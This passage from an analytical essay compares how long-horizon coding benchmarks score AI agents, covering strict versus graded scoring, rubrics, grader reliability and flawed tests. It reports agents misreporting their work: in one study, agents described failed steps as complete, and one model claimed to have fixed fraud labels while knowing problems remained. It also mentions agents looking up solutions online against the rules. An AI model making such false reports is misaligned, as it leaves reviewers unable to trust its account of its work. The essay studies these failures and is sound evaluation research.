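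On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper that gave the 0% result for the original benchmark, its co-author Lieret (2026) announced the first complete rebuild in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 reportedly solved the same task at two settings for reasoning effort, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. At the higher setting it also beat Opus 4.7 on every ProgramBench measure, although Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 12 points on MirrorCode. The order of two models can therefore depend on which rebuilding benchmark they attempt, or perhaps on the effort setting.

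Later figures are much higher. On 1 September, an online index of models listed Claude Fable 5.1 first on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, at 87.6%. LLM Stats' *Program Bench* page lists a different leader, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, with 0.536. The index had scores for only two models and LLM Stats for only one, so neither lead means much. Both numbers are probably average shares of tests passed rather than shares of programs fully rebuilt. Otherwise, models would have gone from rebuilding one program to rebuilding more than half of them in a few months. Comparing 87.6% with the original 0% would therefore most likely mix a graded score with a strict one, though progress may well have been fast.

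### Why one model scored 56% and 0%

The scoring rule can't explain the difference between Opus 4.7's results on the two benchmarks. It passed every test on 56% of MirrorCode tasks, but passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of ProgramBench programs. That is a gap of 53 points even with a more lenient threshold for ProgramBench, so the cause must lie in the tasks or in the conditions of the runs.

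| | MirrorCode (paper) | ProgramBench (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the original program | about 16,000 lines for gotree | median 8,635 lines, from 212 to 2.7 million |
| Tests the agent can run while working | about two thirds | none |
| Programming language | set by the task | chosen by the agent |
| Limit on a run | 1 billion tokens except on large programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps, 6 hours |
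| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for a gotree run | $3.81 on average |

Program size explains at most a small part of the gap. Models did worse on ProgramBench's enormous programs, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, little more than half the size of gotree, and no model fully rebuilt any of those either. The choice of language doesn't help explain the gap, because MirrorCode gives the agent less freedom to choose. When Yang and colleagues required a different language from the original program's, the Claude Opus models did worse, all three GPT models did better and the rest hardly changed.

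The visible tests are probably the most important difference, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. If an agent on MirrorCode fixes every failure among the tests it can see, only the hidden third can still make the run fail. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% chance of passing each check it can't see, independently of the others. On a task with 770 checks, all hidden, it has a 2% chance of passing every one. If it can see two thirds of them and fixes every failure there, the chance is 27%. The benefit could be greater, because fixing a visible failure often fixes hidden ones of the same kind.

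On ProgramBench, the agent has to find its own mistakes by comparing its program with the original. The agents that wrote the tests had the source code and aimed to execute every line of it, while the agent doing the task sees only the documentation and the program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues defend the tests as fair because the agent can discover any expected output by running the same command on the original. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. The expected outputs are therefore available, but the agent still has to think of the inputs, and a test written to reach an obscure line of code may use one that nobody without the source would try.

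The different limits matter less than they appear to. On ProgramBench, agents submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Another 1.9% ran out of time, most of them with Opus 4.6, and a single run reached the cap on steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. But the agents usually stopped with plenty of time left, and Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 calls per program and GPT-5.4 only 16. The gotree run cost about 66 times as much as an average ProgramBench run with the same model.

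Why they stopped is less certain. On MirrorCode, an agent can see from the test tool that its work is unfinished. An agent on ProgramBench gets no such feedback and can easily treat unfinished work as complete. Yang and colleagues also ran every model at its default settings, which may have contributed, since GPT-5.5's first success came at high reasoning effort. However, more work does not always produce better results. Sonnet 4.6 made five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, but reached 95% on about half as many programs.

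The benchmarks also differ in how their programs were chosen. Epoch AI picked 25 that it judged difficult but fair, while Yang and colleagues built 200 tasks with a largely automatic process. ProgramBench may therefore contain more behaviour that is hard to discover. Giving agents two thirds of the ProgramBench tests while they work would show how much of the gap comes from feedback.

### When a product grows request by request

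An agent rebuilding a program has one fixed target, whereas in ordinary software work new requests keep coming and each feature has to fit the existing code. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) presents a benchmark that the coding platform Replit uses to choose models for its service. Agents build 17 web products modelled on well-known software, through 241 successive feature requests. Once a product is finished, an AI agent operates it in a browser and works through a list of test plans, 544 in all. A build counts as a success only if every plan passes.

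The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans on average, so if plans failed independently, an agent that passed 98% of them would complete 52% of its builds (0.98³²), not far below the actual figure. Assuming that the 98% and the 65% belong to the same model, a typical failed build has about two broken plans. These products are nearly finished, unlike most of the failed programs on ProgramBench. How much the failures matter to a customer depends on whether the broken part is the payment page or an unusual way of sorting a list.

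With 32 plans per product, the strict score is also sensitive to grader mistakes. If the browser agent wrongly failed one plan in a hundred, a perfect product would fail 28% of the time. Catasta reports validating the grading procedure to keep the strict score reliable.

Under the strict rule, the pass rate on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. By the independence formula, a rise from about 90% to 98% of plans passed would be enough to produce that jump. That would still be a large improvement, because about one fifth as many plans would fail.

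### When every step must pass

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) applies a strict rule twice, within each step and across all the steps. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on the same code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrades it step by step to version 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one and has its own limit of two to four hours. Most verifiers also check that earlier features still work.

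For most kinds of task, each step simply gets a strict score. In the tasks on making code faster, the step's score is

*r* = *c* × *v*

where *c* is 1 if the program's outputs are still correct and *v* is 1 if the speedup beats that of a reference solution. The speedup is the geometric mean over the functions in that step, with any slowdown counted as no change. An agent that makes two functions 4 and 9 times faster and slows a third one down has a speedup of 3.3. If the reference solution manages 3.4, the step scores zero, even though the code is correct and much faster than before.

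Each model makes four runs per task, and a run counts towards the solve rate only if every step scores 1. Zeng and colleagues also report the share of steps passed, a graded score built from pass-or-fail results. A run that completes Lua 5.1 to 5.4 but fails on 5.5 does not count towards the solve rate and scores four out of five on the partial measure.

| Model | Solve rate | Solved in any of 4 runs | Steps passed |
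|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

The solve rate and the share of steps passed rank the nine models in the same order, apart from a tie on the solve rate, but the gaps between models differ. Opus 5.5 solved 51 of 276 runs and Fable 5.1 solved 49, a lead of 0.7 percentage points. On steps passed, Opus 5.5 leads by 7.7 points. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 passes about one and a half times as many steps and solves nearly three times as many runs. The models did not all use the same harness, so these are comparisons between agents, each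 a model plus its harness.

If the steps were independent, an agent that passed 56.8% of them would solve about 1% of tasks with eight steps, the median length. The actual rate of 18.5% is much higher because successes and failures come in streaks. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some early mistakes surely ruin later work, but hard tasks would produce the same pattern if all their steps were hard. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these explanations by starting agents at later steps from correct reference code.

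The partial measure has a related weakness. Most verifiers retest earlier features, so one fault that the agent never repairs can fail every later step, even if all the new work is good. A low share of steps passed may therefore reflect many faults or a single one.

The strict rule also gives an agent no way to recover from a failed step. Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in 54.7% of runs during the first fifth of a task, and in 19.2% during the last fifth. For all nine models, the sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths. In the tasks that start from nothing, the first step alone requires a complete working system, such as a PHP interpreter whose reference version has about 37,000 lines. An agent that makes a mistake in that step and corrects it in the second can pass every remaining step and still fail the task. ViBench 2.0 would not penalize the corrected mistake, because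 it grades only the finished product.

The failed steps also help explain why agents stopped early on ProgramBench. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, a typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of its budget. Zeng and colleagues analysed a sample of the agents' final reports and found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent described the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named specific failures and stopped anyway. Whether more time would help is unknown, since the agents seldom used all the time they had.

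Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, so visible tests can also encourage an agent to stop too soon. In one task on laying out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. The public tests included only two cases with floating elements, while the hidden tests had 22. MirrorCode's visible tests may be more useful because they come from the same collection as its hidden tests. Successful runs on Multi-step SWE tended to check their work against something independent of the agent's own expectations. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, an Opus 5.5 run built an established test suite and fixed the faults it revealed. A Gemini 4 Argon run tested only against one existing implementation and failed.

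## How graded scores are built and what they reveal

A rebuilding task is easy to give a graded score because its tests all have the same form, so the passes can simply be counted. But many long tasks mix different requirements, such as speed, correct output, readable code and an accurate final report, so someone has to decide how much each is worth and which failures outweigh everything else. Four common designs are weighted subtasks, a continuous measure of performance, a rubric with blocking criteria, and a strict headline score reported alongside a graded one.

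### One submission under four designs

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that imports customer records and make it able to resume after an interruption. The agent's version imports records correctly in normal use and has accurate documentation. It handles 80 of 100 malformed files. It runs three times as fast as the original, while an expert's version runs four times as fast. But it loses some records when it resumes an interrupted import.

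| Design | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five subtasks with equal weights | (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.75 + 0) / 5 | 0.71 |
| Continuous measure of speed | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Rubric, lost records set the score to zero | blocking criterion failed | 0 |
| Rubric, lost records cap the score at 0.60 | the lower of 0.71 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Strict headline with a graded score beside it | one essential requirement failed | fail, with 0.71 beside it |

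The speed measure gives the highest score because it doesn't count the lost records. It would give zero if the developers had included an interrupted import in the correctness checks. Zero is the most useful of these scores for someone deciding whether to install this importer, but a researcher who wants to know whether agents are getting better at such work learns more from 0.71.

### Weighted subtasks: Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

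Each of the 46 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has its own small set of subtasks. When a run ends, a grading program gives each subtask a score *r* between 0 and 1 and combines them using weights *w*:

*R* = Σ*wr* / Σ*w*

Subtasks have equal weights by default, though Li and colleagues give the final goal a higher weight in some tasks. Some subtasks are simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others are scored on a continuous scale, so a reproduced measurement might earn full marks if it is close enough to the reference value, and less as the error grows. A third kind averages results over many episodes, for example by measuring the share of a game's levels that the agent wins. The checks the agent can see carry little weight, and most of the score depends on hidden, harder inputs.

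The strict rule, *R* = 1, gives 10 of the 17 models a score of zero. At the 0.95 threshold, 6.4% of runs pass, and most of the others earn partial credit. Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit is necessary to rank models at this level of difficulty.

The best evidence for graded scores comes from two models at the bottom of the table. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both solved no tasks at the 0.95 threshold, but their mean scores were 0.25 and 0.10. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the gap of 0.15 is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real.

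Even with a somewhat larger standard deviation, the gap would still be about two standard errors. The strict results are much less informative, because a model that passes 6% of such tasks on average would still score zero in about one of every 17 runs of all 46 tasks.

The evidence is weaker for models with similar scores. Among the four models that each solved one task at 0.95, mean scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. With the same assumed variation and one run per task, the 0.05 difference is smaller than its standard error. Partial credit breaks the tie, but another set of runs could easily reverse the order.

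Li and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.74 between pass rate and mean score, which they take as a sign that the two measure different things. Noise could also produce that figure, because 14 of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer, so one lucky run could move a model past several others on pass rate.

The 90-minute limit affects what partial credit measures. Li and colleagues classified how 660 unsuccessful runs ended, and 79% of them ran out of time while the agent was still working. Those runs scored low, averaging between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. A slow model that would have finished in three hours can therefore score lower than a fast one that would have got stuck, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking partly reflects speed. Close comparisons are also doubtful because GPT-5.3 Codex used a different harness from the other models. In addition,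 Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to adjust the difficulty of the tasks, which may have made them unusually hard for that model.

Partial credit is therefore useful here but not necessary, because easier tasks or more runs would also separate some of the tied models. A lower pass threshold would help a little, since Kimi K2.6's best run scored 0.94.

Graded scores can also show where agents stop. In 14 runs, the agent chose to stop with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Seven models stopped on the same task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Such similar results probably mean that the models all missed the same requirement or that the grader has a fault, so the task is worth checking. Pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden this pattern by giving all seven models a zero.

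### Continuous measures: FrontierSWE

Some tasks have no clear end point, because a program can always be faster or a forecast more accurate. FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, has many such tasks. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes one from version 1, in which the agent has to speed up part of a language model made by IBM. The verifier first runs the agent's code on hidden inputs to check that its results are acceptably close to those of a trusted version. If they are, the verifier measures the code's speed and compares it with that of a hidden version that is already optimised. Only two runs came near that version's speed. Agents generally understood the model's structure but struggled to make the code faster while keeping its output accurate.

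A raw speed has to be converted before anyone can average it with results from other tasks. If *x* is the agent's speedup and *e* is the expert's, one simple scale is

(*x* − 1) / (*e* − 1)

which gives 0 for no improvement and 1 for matching the expert. A logarithmic scale, log *x* / log *e*, has the same endpoints but gives equal credit for each doubling of speed. On the first scale, the importer that is three times as fast scores 0.67. On the second it scores 0.79. The simple ratio in the table above gave 0.75, but that ratio would also give 0.25 to an agent that changed nothing.

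The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose an expert makes two programs nine times faster. Agent A makes both three times faster, while agent B makes one six times faster and leaves the other unchanged. On a linear scale from 0 for no speedup to 1 for matching the expert, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.31. On a logarithmic scale with the same endpoints, A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.41. Both scales are valid, but the logarithmic one gives relatively more credit for steady improvement and less for a single large gain.

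Another approach is to compare models only with each other. CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* lists "dominance" scores for 11 models on version 1, from 83% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 24% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The scores average 50%, as expected if dominance is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. This measure avoids the choice of scale because it only records which model did better. But it also discards the size of the difference, so a model that was 1% faster than every rival on every task would have a dominance of 100%. Adding a weak model to the list would also raise the other models' scores. Prime Intellect reported at the launch of version 1 that agents failed almost all of the tasks, so a high dominance score doesn't mean that a model can do them.

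Version 2, released in September 2026, has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. They include rewriting the version-control program git in the Zig language and training a weather-forecasting model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each run gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the headline score is the mean over five runs, averaged across tasks. Unlike dominance, a score on a fixed scale doesn't have to fall when a better model is added. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five runs, which are the graded counterparts of the any-of-k and all-of-k rates.

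### Blocking criteria: FrontierCode and ExpertCrowd-SWE

A patch can work and still be unfit to merge into a project. When METR (2025) reviewed agents' code by hand, it looked for poor documentation and missing tests as well as faulty behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that includes such requirements in the score. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote rubrics for its 150 tasks and marked the criteria they would insist on before merging. A solution passes if it meets all of these blocking criteria, and its score is then the weighted total of the rubric items it satisfies.

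Unlike the graded score in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, this one gives no credit to failed solutions, and it takes some away from successful ones that fall short on style or readability. The mean score therefore cannot exceed the pass rate. The graded score helps distinguish clean solutions from acceptable ones, but it does not separate models that fail every task.

The first results, from June 2026, also show how much the choice of tasks matters. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. These sets overlap, so it is possible to work out the score on the 50 easiest tasks, which comes to about 87%. The same calculation gives about 79% for Kimi K2.6, which scored 3.8% on the hardest 50. Opus 4.8 therefore scored three and a half times as much as Kimi K2.6 on the hardest tasks, but only a tenth more on the easiest. (The calculation assumes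 that each model did best at the same reasoning effort on every set, since Cognition reports only the best one.)

A blocking criterion depends on someone's judgement about which flaws deserve a zero. In one task, the agent has to send every warning through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the same output. The user sees the same text, but a blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the function, so the solution scores zero. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. But a reviewer could fix the code in a minute, and the rule gives the solution the same score as one that doesn't compile.

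According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the scoring rules now also give zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example to look up a solution.

A cap is a milder alternative. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine caps with blocking criteria in a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from the Toptal network. If an essential property is missing, the score can't exceed a limit such as 0.60. Breaking a more basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests unedited, sets it to zero. (They call the first kind of rule a blocker and the second a gate, so a "blocker" in ExpertCrowd-SWE is not a blocking criterion in the sense used here.) For criterion scores *c* and weights *w* that add up to 1, the score of a run is:

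- 0 if a blocking criterion fails
- otherwise, the lower of Σ*wc* and the cap if an essential property is missing
- otherwise, Σ*wc*

Each of the seven models made five runs per task. The third column of figures below is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Graded score | Runs with full credit | Average score of the other runs | Points lost to caps and zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 55% | 3.7 |
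| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 53% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 33% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 32% | 2.9 |

The two measures rank the models in almost the same order but show very different gaps between them. Opus 5.5 has about twice the graded score of Grok 4.6 and about 27 times as many runs with full credit. Among the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the three below it on the graded score, while all four have full-credit rates between 1% and 4%. The graded score doesn't separate the last three from each other, and Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance on either measure.

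The average doesn't show how consistently those two models succeeded. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned it on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 for only nine. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Opus 5.5. This may have raised those models' scores, because an agent that runs out of steps has often been struggling with the task.

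Caps and zeros together affected about one run in ten. Without them, the top four models would stay in the same order, but Grok 4.6 would rise from last to fifth, because it lost more points than the two models just above it. Replacing the caps with zeros, as in FrontierCode, could have a larger effect. Assuming every cap is 0.60, giving the capped runs zero would lower Opus 5.5's score by another 7.4 points and GPT-6 Astra's by another 5.0, cutting Opus's lead from 3.6 points to 1.2. Runs that missed an essential property but already scored below the cap would also drop to zero, so either model could come first.

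### A strict headline: sudo L7

Some benchmark developers calculate a graded score but lead with the pass-or-fail result. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that senior software engineers wrote for the company Surge AI. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and the best response is sometimes to write no code. An AI grader reads the trajectory, runs the code and judges the attempt against a hidden rubric. Each criterion has a severity level, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two levels. Criteria in the lower levels count only towards a graded score, which does not appear on the leaderboard.

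Heiner and colleagues justify the strict rule by comparing the agent to a coworker. If one confident claim in a coworker's report turns out to be false, a reviewer starts to doubt the rest. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it knew that problems remained. Sonnet 5.5 described the one bug it had fixed and explained what it couldn't fix without the real data.

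This is a good reason for a strict rule when nobody will check the work, because a false report then does more harm than an unfinished repair. The reason is weaker when an engineer will review everything and would rather start from the version with more repairs. A score based on the code alone would probably favour Opus 5.5 in this case, while the strict rule favours accurate reporting.

Several models score well above zero under the strict rule here, whereas in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench the rule pushes every model towards zero. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed between 31% and 34%, and the other 13 models passed at most 18.9%. One reason is that only 374 of the 1,287 criteria can fail an attempt, or about six per task. If these criteria were independent,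 an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each one would pass about half its attempts. If it had to pass 2,000 tests instead, the same agent would practically never succeed. A strict rule is much more informative when it covers a few serious requirements than when it covers every check.

More than half of those 374 criteria are unrelated to whether the code works. In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. The app already had this feature, but Opus 5.5 built another version, with 267 passing tests. Scored by the share of tests passed, the work would get 100%, even though the project would now have two systems for the same job. The rubric instead checks whether the agent points out the existing feature. FrontierCode's criteria apply only to the patch, so they could penalise the duplicate code but not a misleading report about it.

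### How much do the weights matter?

One objection to graded scores is that their weights are arbitrary. Equal weights don't solve this, because splitting one subtask into two doubles its influence. Counting passed tests gives more weight to features that have more tests. A strict pass-or-fail rule needs no weights, but it treats every requirement as essential, which is also a judgement about importance.

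The choice of weights often has a limited effect, though. In the importer example, the score is 0.71 with equal weights, and it stays between 0.59 and 0.79 as long as no subtask counts for more than twice as much as another. That range is too wide for comparing two agents at 0.70 and 0.72, but any score within it shows that the importer partly works but is unfinished.

Rankings are more stable still, because the same weights apply to every model. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each does better than the other on at least one subtask, and then the subtask scores are more useful than the total. Benchmark developers can check how stable a ranking is by recalculating it with several sets of weights. The ExpertCrowd-SWE result without caps and zeros is a partial check, because it changes the penalties but not the weights.

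### Credit for the easy parts

Partial credit may also reward work that hardly matters, or work that the agent didn't do. In an extreme case from SWE-bench, an agent that changed nothing could pass 51 of 52 tests. ExpertCrowd-SWE prevents this with an automatic check that accepts a task only if the expert's solution scores 1, while the untouched code and a change that only adds comments both score 0. Conditions that the original code already meets, such as passing the project's own tests, can serve as blocking criteria with no weight, so that an agent earns nothing for leaving them intact but scores 0 if it breaks one.

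Credit for easy work that the agent really does is harder to deal with. If 30% of the weight goes to subtasks that every agent completes, all scores rise and the gaps between them shrink by 30%, but the order stays the same. The greater risk is that a respectable average hides a hard part that no agent has completed. Giving the final goal extra weight helps, but publishing scores for each subtask helps more. Low scores can also suggest where agents get stuck. On ExpertCrowd-SWE's hardest task, which involves adding an export feature to a compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. They probably all complete the same small part and then fail at the same obstacle.

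### Can AI judges grade a rubric reliably?

The reliability of AI graders matters much more for sudo L7, where an AI grader decides every criterion, than for ExpertCrowd-SWE, where criteria judged by a language model carry less than 1% of the total weight. Heiner and colleagues compared three AI graders with software engineers on 293 verdicts. Each grader agreed with an engineer on 85% or 86% of them, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). The graders differed more from one another when choosing the better of two attempts. One made the same choice as the engineer in 14 of 15 pairs, and another in only nine.

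These figures may be somewhat too favourable. When the three graders agreed, the engineers saw their shared verdict before giving their own, which could have influenced them. The grader used for the leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol, was also not one of the three, although Heiner and colleagues report that it was on a par with the best in an internal comparison.

Grading mistakes distort results more under a strict rule, as the browser tests in ViBench 2.0 also showed. If a grader had an independent 15% chance of getting each criterion wrong, an attempt that deserved to pass all six essential criteria would pass only 38% of the time. Fable 5.2's 52.2% pass rate suggests that real errors on the essential criteria are rarer than this or tend to occur together. Under a graded rule, the same mistakes would shrink the average gap between models by 30% without changing their expected order. Biased mistakes,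 such as a grader favoring its own developer's models, could still change that order.

Rubrics written by experts can make AI judges more consistent. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), three AI judges scored the same 92 runs in which agents turned visual designs into web pages. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between judges was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced engineers. The engineers' rubrics referred to events that a judge could find in the trajectory, such as creating a file of shared colours and fonts before building the page components.

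The improvement may not come entirely from the experts, because the number of rubrics also changed. Agreement between the Claude and GPT judges rose only from 0.63 to 0.64, while the Gemini judge agreed with both much more than before. More importantly, judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On individual runs, the kappa between the AI judges and a human expert was only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the way the agents worked. Human and AI judges still ranked the same two agents above the third. AI judges with a good rubric may therefore be adequate for finding large differences between agents over many runs, but a single run's score is much less reliable.

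### What does a score of 67% mean?

A pass rate of 67% means that the agent completed two thirds of its attempts. A graded score of 67% could come from an agent that finishes two thirds of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest, or from one that completes two thirds of every task but finishes none. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE table, Opus 5.5 is between these extremes. It earned full credit on about a quarter of its runs and averaged 55% on the others.

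Fixed reference points make the scale easier to interpret. If 0 is the original code and 1 is an expert's solution, readers can tell how far the agent got by the rubric's measure, but not how much work is left. A change that scores 0.55 might need one more hour from an engineer, or it might have a design fault that forces the engineer to start again.

Publishing both a pass rate and a graded score helps, as long as readers don't overinterpret small disagreements between them. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks that go beyond coding, lists both for each model. Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 43.4% and a graded score of 71.6%, while GPT-6 Astra has 42.6% and 73.1%. The published percentages are consistent with one attempt per task, in which case the pass rates differ by a single task. Opus 5.5 has the higher pass rate and GPT-6 Astra the higher graded score,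 but neither gap is large enough to show which model is better.

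## Do test verdicts agree with human review and with better tests?

Weights, caps and thresholds all use the verdicts of individual checks. If a check passes faulty code or fails good code, the mistake enters the score under every rule. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by asking people to review code that the tests have already graded and by auditing the tests themselves. Most of this evidence comes from tasks much shorter than rebuilding a program.

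### METR's two review studies

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked without seeing the developers' tests and passed all of them in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points.

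METR's staff then reviewed 15 runs by hand, each on a different issue. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One didn't implement the core behaviour correctly. METR estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time the original work took.

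In one case, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. Its version passed all the tests, and METR considered it functionally correct. But the agent hadn't tested or documented it properly, and it had written new code to count characters when the library could already do that. METR estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes.

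Four runs are too few to estimate how often tests and reviewers disagree. If half of all test-passing patches were fit to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic harness with little tuning.

METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and asked them to ignore missing tests.

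Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treats that figure as the ceiling and divides each model's merge rate by it. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 34.9 points before it.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

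The ceiling is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and about 30 at the high end, so a gap remains in either case.

METR also converted both verdicts into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
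| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers, who rejected more of its patches for poor code quality. The exact time horizons are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. But the change in order suggests that tests can miss differences between models in addition to overrating all of them.

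METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model tested dates from September 2025. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were state of the art at release.

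### Correct solutions that fail and wrong ones that pass

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unfit to merge. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this for the harder tasks. OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

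The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

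The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

METR counted failed patches that were correct, while OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. The share of failures that are grading mistakes also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept no wrong ones. Grading mistakes would then make up about 4% of the failures for a model that correctly solves 30% of tasks, and about 47% for a model that correctly solves 90%. Tests that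 were good enough for weak models can therefore be poor at ranking strong ones.

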